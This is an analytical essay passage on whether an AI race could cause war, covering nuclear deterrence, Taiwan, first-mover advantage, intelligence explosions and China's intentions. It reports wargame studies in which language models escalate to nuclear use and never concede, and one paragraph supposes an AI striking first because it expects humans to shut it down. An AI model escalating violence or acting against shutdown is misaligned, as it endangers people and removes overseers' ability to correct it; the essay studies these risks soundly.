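Nuclear powers deter each other through second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with weapons that survived it. Countries protect these weapons by hiding them in submarines and on mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might defeat this capability by finding the weapons before anyone fires them or by intercepting the missiles that survive.

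Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND volume, doubts that AGI could do either reliably. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. If there were 100 hidden launchers and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, the chance would be about 90%, leaving a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also could not be sure of these figures, because nobody can rehearse such a strike. A single flaw in its sensors might spare dozens of launchers.

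The defender can also make the task harder. It can add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move submarines into large lakes beyond the reach of enemy navies. To get past missile defenses, it can use hypersonic missiles or orbiting weapons that change course at random. Fearon points out that it could even do without missiles by smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defenses can't stop.

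If Fearon is right, a well-informed government has much less reason to fear a rival's AGI and therefore less reason to attack. His argument is persuasive about how a contest between a determined attacker and a determined defender would end, but less reassuring about the years before that. Submarines and missiles take a long time to build, and several of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. A bomb hidden near an enemy port to deter a war could start one if someone found it during a crisis. Fearon acknowledges that states might run new risks while restoring their deterrents.

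He considers a planned first strike unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He is more worried about a severe crisis in which one side attacks preemptively because it fears the other is about to strike. This could happen even if neither side had a working first-strike capability. Mueller likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more to preventive attacks than what AGI can actually do.

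### Command systems and shorter decisions

A state that couldn't destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons might try to use a cyberattack to cut them off from the people who give the orders. Fearon expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. Countries can also isolate command systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* notes that defenders could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If that made the weapons more secure, nuclear war would become less likely.

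Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had been hacked, and that both sides might go to war expecting to win. Fearon, by contrast, concludes that since neither side could be sure its systems were clean, both would lose confidence in any complex military operation, which might make them a little less willing to start one. Either effect is possible, depending on whether leaders suspect that their systems are compromised. A government that has recently discovered intruders in its networks will probably be cautious, while one that has found nothing may be overconfident.

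AI could also leave people less time to make decisions. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In such a war, automated forces on each side would respond to the other's moves at machine speed and do serious damage before any human understood what was happening. Brundage fears that hotlines between leaders would be too slow to stop it.

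Mueller, by contrast, assumes that wars do not start by accident, and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. Both views can be right if a flash war would differ from past crises, in which people had to carry out each step and could refuse. The danger of automation therefore depends on how much authority governments give to machines.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect this limit. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. A weaker state that was losing ground might want such a system because it could guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed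 the country's leaders. Survey experiments cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) suggest that automation may also make a nuclear threat more credible by giving humans less control over carrying it out.

A race would increase the pressure to automate military decisions, because a state that expects its rival's forces to react faster will want its own to keep up. Delegating decisions to AI could sometimes make them more rational, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, but current AI may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and adversaries can manipulate it. AI could also influence decisions that people still make. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning might rely on an AI system's assessment of whether it was real.

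### How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models do when they make or recommend such decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models by putting them, one at a time, in charge of eight invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another early study, models playing a US-China wargame without nuclear options could be more aggressive than national security experts.

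Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have not been clearly more peaceful. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
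|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often models chose all-out war. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose severe nuclear escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one changed it to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. But no model chose any of the eight options for conceding something to the other side, even when losing.

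GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Still, a state that expects its rival to have AGI by a certain date is in a similar position, since it may think it has to act by then or lose for good.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on single decisions instead of long games and found them less likely to use nuclear weapons. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, and most of these responses were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them most often, in 1.9% of responses, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation. When the researchers asked the same question five times with the options in a different order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models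 were most likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons when advising North Korea.

These experiments can't show how likely a war is, because the models had nothing at stake and Payne's format, in which every game had a winner, may have discouraged compromise. The models' inconsistency is more informative than their level of aggression, because a general can learn to allow for an adviser who is always hawkish but not for one whose advice changes with the order of the options.

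### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that uncertainty is a greater danger than AGI itself. She notes that between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects a similar period before AGI arrives and thinks it would be safer to get through it quickly. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and states could run crisis simulations using shared methods.

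Kreps's argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, computing power and other signs of a rival's progress, and she admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may lose out. A race, however, pushes both sides toward secrecy. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so her fast path might be slower than the one many AI executives expect.

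Better information would remove only one cause of war. In the example of the two states quarreling over something worth 100, both knew the odds exactly and still fought, because the rising side could not commit itself to restraint. A clear view of a rival's progress would reassure a state if the rival was far from AGI, but could help it time an attack if the rival was close. Faster development would also leave the two sides less time to find a way to make promises credible. Brundage, who sees the pace itself as destabilizing, thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers took years to develop the concepts and channels that steadied the Cold War.

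### Taiwan

A war over AI could begin with an attack on a data center or with a crisis over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

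An AI race could lead to war partly by making both sides care more about the outcome of a confrontation. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Neither can safely conquer the other, so the side willing to accept more risk of nuclear war has the advantage. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed that Taiwan's chip factories would decide who got AGI, both would accept more risk.

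China could also slow American AI by destroying or blockading Taiwan's factories, even if it couldn't capture them intact. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, but they also make this more tempting, because the less China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if production stops. This risk would shrink as the United States and its allies built more plants elsewhere, though China might then feel pressed to act while Taiwan's factories still mattered.

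AI could also change the military balance around Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting with AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, which its missiles already threaten to do. But he expects AI to favor defenders on the whole, because an invading force has to expose itself to move forward. Mueller observes that even if a war over Taiwan began for reasons unrelated to AI, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its enemy.

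### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues describe war as one of three dangers of a race. Another is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. The third, which they consider new in the history of arms races, is that humans could lose control of AI. A country has to escape all three to benefit. If it had a 60% chance of being first, a 90% chance of avoiding war and an 80% chance of keeping control, and these chances were independent, it would have a 43% chance of success.

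A government that reduces one danger of an AI race can increase another. A long lead makes a country less likely to be overtaken and gives its developers time for safety work, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack. In a close race, the country that is behind may prefer to keep racing rather than attack, but developers on both sides have more reason to skip precautions. Aschenbrenner's strategy requires a lead long enough for safety work and a rival that watches the lead grow without using force. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to take the rival's restraint for granted.

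The logic of preventive war could also apply between humans and AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that if humans feared an AI takeover, and an AI expected humans to shut it down, each might have a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

Clark asks whether advisers should tell policymakers how powerful AI might become if knowing this makes an attack more likely. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to take much care in building it. The effect of telling them depends largely on what they learn to fear. If they fear only a rival's victory, they have reason to race or attack. If they also fear that nobody could control the winning system, they may still want to stop the rival's project by force, but they have an equally good reason to stop their own, and they can offer to do so if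 the rival also holds back.

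## Whether the first to AGI could dominate its rivals

A government has little reason to race to AGI, or to attack a rival that is close to it, unless it believes whoever gets there first can dominate everyone else. No country has ever had a decisive strategic advantage over all the others, so this belief rests on forecasts of how AI will improve and how quickly those improvements will add to military power.

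### One threshold or a wide gap

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI capability and compare two ways a country could come to dominate its rivals. AI at a certain level may let a country dominate any other with weaker AI, even one only a single level behind. Or dominance may require a large lead, such as being at level 30 when a rival is at level 15.

Suppose two countries each advance by one level a month and the leader is three months ahead. If dominance depends on reaching a certain level, the leader gets there three months early and can try to stop its rival from ever reaching it. If dominance instead requires a 15-level lead, the leader never achieves it at this pace, however powerful its AI becomes. Even if the leader doubled its speed, it would need another year to open that gap.

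The racing view depends on something close to a threshold, because only then can a country lose everything by finishing a close second. If the advantage depends on the size of the gap instead, a country can protect itself by staying near the leader, which is usually cheaper than leading. A threshold is most plausible for a single military capability, such as the power to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Even crossing a real threshold may not bring dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not dominate the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs.

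### How slowly armies change

General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers keep improving for decades, are used in nearly every industry, and need many other inventions before they deliver their benefits. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) judged what AI might do by studying how electricity changed armies and navies.

Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns, rather than the rays of destruction that commentators in the 1890s expected. Militaries adopted these technologies late, and American factories did not electrify widely until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to breakthroughs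 in the early 2010s, so a similar lag would delay its full military effects until around the 2050s.

AGI might shorten this lag considerably. Armies were short of electricians, who could earn about $100 a month in American industry before the First World War but only $40 as army sergeants. A country with AGI could run as many AI engineers as its chips allowed. But it would still have to persuade its admirals, replace equipment and retrain units. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that autonomy distinguishes some AI from electricity, and their single historical case can't show how fast a technology would spread if it could do much of the work of adoption itself.

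They also find that slow change can still favor stronger countries. Russia had good electric mines, and its submarines were not far behind Britain's, because a small group of specialists could build and run them. But it had almost no electrical industry. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces had detailed Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. A country with both advanced AI and the industry to use it could likewise gain an advantage over time. That is a reason to spread AI widely through the economy, but reaching AGI a few months early would add little to that advantage.

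Armies also need weapons in large numbers. The United States built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, and Ding and Dafoe cite historians who give mass production much of the credit for the Allied victory. An AGI might design a better drone quickly, but factories would still have to produce it in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI could speed up manufacturing enough in the short term, because robotics has advanced comparatively slowly. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this limit. They may, but people would have to build the first ones using existing factories, and a rival's AI would be improving in the meantime.

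### How followers catch up

It usually takes more resources to reach a new level of AI than to match one that someone else has already reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises AI by one level. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute is then one level behind, however much compute the leader has. To be 15 levels ahead, the leader would need a quadrillion times its rival's compute. Better algorithms could change this, because a discovery that makes training more efficient need not depend on having more chips.

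Followers also learn from what leaders publish. A paper can reveal a method that took months of failed experiments to find, and anyone can run, study and build on a model whose weights are public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the number of open-weight models and the movement of researchers between laboratories and countries as evidence that no real race has begun. If one did begin, governments would probably close these channels, so the leader's advantage could grow.

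Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is harder to prevent because companies sell those answers to the public. In September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot had already attributed Kimi K3's gains to its own changes in architecture. The Chinese commentator She Zongming pointed out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, brought further improvement in October, after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without distillation, though the company could have collected the answers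 earlier.

Rivals can't distill a model that its owner keeps private, because distillation requires querying the model. A leader that expected an intelligence explosion could stop releasing its best systems. It would lose revenue, but rivals would be unable to copy those systems through distillation.

A rival could get around this by stealing the leading model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, on which a company at the top level could withstand the best-resourced operations of a hostile state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take far longer than a few months. A state that stole the weights would erase the leader's advantage overnight, provided it had people able to improve the model and chips to run it. A thief with a seventh as many chips could run only a seventh as many copies, and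 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Stolen weights also go out of date, very quickly in an intelligence explosion, so the thief would have to keep stealing.

### The lag today

The gap between closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough measure of how far followers trail. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag increases by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

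Followers are further behind in hacking, which is closer to military power than what most tests measure. The research group Epoch AI measured general ability in early 2026. In October, its staff members Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a comparison of cyber skills in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* and warned that some scores came from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own comparison in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks made some time after January 2025, separated public tests from private ones.

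| Source | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public scores overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true lead is therefore probably longer than three months, but there is little sign that it is years. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities, so the gap had narrowed.

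A follower can also do harm without catching up. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. To dominate such a rival, a leader would have to be able to withstand its attacks as well as launch stronger ones.

### How months could become generations

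The best reply to these arguments is that they apply to normal times, and an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into one of generations.

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025). AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. The software loop is the most likely to concentrate power because it could take place inside one company and could run fastest, since it needs no new hardware. The loops that involve chips would start more slowly and depend on suppliers in many countries, which would spread the gains and give rivals time to respond. A decisive lead is therefore much more likely if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion.

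Whether the first developer to reach AGI could dominate its rivals depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far makes software 2^r times as good, that AI does all new research, and that the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The table shows how many times as good the leader's software is as that of a rival three months behind on the same path, if the first doubling takes six months.

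| Returns to research | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| r = 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| r = 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 52 |

With r at 2, the same three-month lead gives little advantage for a year and a half, then an enormous one. But the formula implies that software becomes infinitely good about two weeks later, which is impossible. If software could only become ten times as good as it was at the start, the leader would reach that limit after 14 months, with software about twice as good as its rival's, and the rival would catch up three months later. An explosion therefore gives a decisive lead only if progress accelerates and software can improve a great deal before reaching a limit.

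The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it would do either. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he objects that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest step in a process holds back the rest, and that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in ability. In terms of the model, he expects r to be low or to fall. His objections are strong against indefinite acceleration but weaker against a one-year burst, which might be all a leader needed.

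### What is known about AI speeding up AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October 2026, working without help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

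These are measures of tasks, and research as a whole may speed up much less. If AI did a share f of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Doing half the work would double the speed, doing 90% would multiply it by ten, and doing 99% by a hundred. Steady progress in automation could therefore bring modest gains for years and then a sudden jump when little human work was left. OpenAI's 46% can't be used in this formula because it covers only one kind of task. In September, the company wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress behind its measures of activity, and that people still decided which ideas to pursue. Computing power may be one such bottleneck. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents,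 which use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI helps its own work. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The October statement deserves more weight because it rested on measurements. Both could be true if each new model takes more work than the last and AI help keeps progress from slowing.

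AI has done worst at having new ideas, the part of research that an intelligence explosion would need most. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The test covered only one method, and the agents might do better on another, but Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested models on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart report that models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,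 found that even the two newest leading models did not meet the standard for an Epoch employee.

None of this rules out an explosion soon. OpenAI's success rates doubled or better in seven months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of late 2026, though, the evidence shows AI speeding up parts of research under human direction, and a lead of a few months does not yet grow into a much larger one.

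### How long a lead would have to be

The size of a developer's technological advantage is the length of its lead multiplied by the speed of progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal speed, is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The table converts three leads into years of progress at today's speed.

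| Lead | Today's speed | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 years | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 7 months | 0.6 years | 6 years | 58 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

Aschenbrenner's model of a decisive advantage is the Gulf War, in which the coalition's technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does today, a country would need a two-year lead to open a 20-year gap. With a three-month lead, technology would have to advance 80 times faster. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so a 20-year gap might not be decisive against Russia or China.

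The leader would have to use its advantage before its rivals caught up. If both sides need a year to build a new weapon in quantity, a rival three months behind can field it three months after the leader does. The production time doesn't change that gap, but it gives the rival a year's warning in which to hide its forces, steal the designs or sabotage the work. The more the leader depends on physical production, the more of its lead passes while rivals can see what it is building.

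### Keeping control while pulling ahead

Such fast progress would also be the hardest to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a fast intelligence explosion might not give any country a decisive advantage, because a country would need to stay in control of the AI to have one. The leading country would gain nothing if the AI took over or if society broke down under the pace of change.

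This is a good argument, and it could go further, because a country that loses control ends up far worse off than one that held back. If dominance is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and losing control −6, a 10% chance of losing control cancels everything a country would gain by racing while its rival holds back.

The argument does not show that losing control is likely, and a proponent can answer that the leader would slow down at the dangerous moment. Aschenbrenner suggests a six-month pause. If its rival kept going, a leader that was three months ahead would end the pause three months behind. A leader that was seven months ahead would still have a one-month lead, which would equal about eight years of progress at today's speed if progress were a hundred times faster.

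## Whether China is racing

A decisive advantage from AGI would be a reason to hurry only if somebody else might gain it first. American proponents of racing believe that China will try to get there first whatever the United States does. They could be wrong that China is racing now. Even if it is, they could be wrong that nothing would change that.

### Signs of a race

A government that expected AGI to decide who dominates the world would probably make it an official goal, pay for frontier models, concentrate the country's best chips in a few projects and forbid its companies to share their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum looked for such signs in 2025 and concluded that nobody was in a race to AGI yet. They cited the open models, the mobility of researchers and how little governments were investing in the most advanced systems. Rendall and colleagues saw nothing in 2026 like the secrecy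 and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

Secrecy is a useful sign of what a country is competing for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a country preparing for a war with AI weapons would keep its frontier systems even from third countries, which might leak them. A country that mainly wanted economic supremacy would have more reason to sell them abroad.

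China's official statements are hard to interpret. The government deliberates in private, so, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), scholars have to infer its intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of its rules. A secret AGI program is possible, but a large one would need many chips in buildings that satellites can photograph.

### China's official goals

In 2017 China's State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defense circles. But its target for the size of the industry was fairly ordinary. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* puts the target, 1 trillion yuan by 2030, at about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast for the same year was $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. Planners who expected AGI by then would surely have set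 a higher target.

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this commits it to very little. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

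In December 2026, an official of that commission named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for new applications (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). China also has more than 30 national bases for testing applications. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. This is good evidence of where the government directs most of its effort, though a secret program would be unlikely to appear in a public plan.

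Beliefs in Beijing may be changing. In 2025 most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, according to an article in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Leaders who came to believe in an intelligence explosion would have new reasons both to be cautious and to race.

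### Where the race story comes from

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the fullest case against the idea of a US-China race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion that a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supported the view that it was racing. He did find a race to AGI, but among mostly American companies. He accepted that AI might one day give its leader a lasting global advantage, so he was disputing whether China was racing more than whether winning would matter.

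*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to get what they wanted from Washington. One of the co-authors recounted much of this history in *Transformer*. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data.

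The story could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. But its repetition by companies with contracts and regulations at stake is weak evidence of a race, and so is Washington's belief in one. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

### Chinese companies, money and chips

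The best evidence that China is racing comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited him to argue that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The leaders of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who thinks Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

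Alibaba's $53 billion plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence and can pay for a serious attempt, but not that the Chinese government has adopted the goal. The sum is also too small to outspend American companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

Amadori and colleagues cite two signs of interest from the Chinese state itself. One is an investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, which they attribute to the government, citing an announcement by the Bank of China. The other is a report that the authorities warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, in case American officials detained them or pressed them for secrets. The travel warning is the stronger sign because it suggests the kind of secrecy expected in a race, whereas general spending on AI and robotics could be ordinary industrial policy.

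China also supports its own chip industry, but it has far less computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia because its chips are both weaker and fewer. Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

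These figures are better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions. A government short of chips might look uninterested in a race it would gladly enter if it had more. But it could still pool the chips it had in one project, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so.

Chinese laboratories also keep giving away the weights of leading models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model when *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) described it in August. It did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A laboratory behind the frontier loses little by releasing its weights and gains users abroad, so it might stop if it took the lead. But for now, China lets its best laboratories publish their work, so it is not treating AI like a nuclear weapon. Most plausibly, several Chinese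 companies were trying to build AGI in late 2026, but the Chinese state was not racing to it.

### How one side's safety threatens the other

China could still start racing in response to the United States. In a security dilemma, a state tries to make itself safer, but other states can't tell whether it means to defend itself or attack them, and their responses leave everyone less safe. AI makes the problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

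Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead partly so that American developers can spend some of it on safety. The same lead would look like preparation for domination to Chinese officials, who could see the data centers but not the intention to pause.

A government that wants to reassure a rival should avoid steps that an aggressor would be much more likely to take than a government that only wants to be safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington wants to dominate China and an 80% chance that it only wants to be safe. If a government bent on domination would restrict chip exports with 90% probability, and a merely fearful one with 60%, Beijing should raise its estimate from 20% to 27% when it sees the restrictions. A national AGI program would be a clearer signal. If the probabilities for that step were 90% and 20%, the estimate would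 rise from 20% to 53%.

### What American pressure has changed

The United States hasn't raced consistently either. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022. According to Transformer, concern about AGI was part of the reason, and after ChatGPT appeared officials came to see the controls as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. The controls therefore count as racing under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, which includes slowing competitors. The Trump administration has since loosened the controls repeatedly, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. David Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less incentive to build its own.

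The controls have held China back. Somala and Bye conclude that they restrict Huawei's most important ways to expand and make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. The controls have probably also made China more determined to do without American technology. After Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspicions about its chips, an analysis by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) predicted a harder push for self-sufficiency in both chips and software. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Self-sufficiency is a different goal from AGI, however, and a country might want its own chips just because a foreign government could cut off the supply. Still, by pushing China to build its own chip industry, the controls may have made it more able to race later if it chose.

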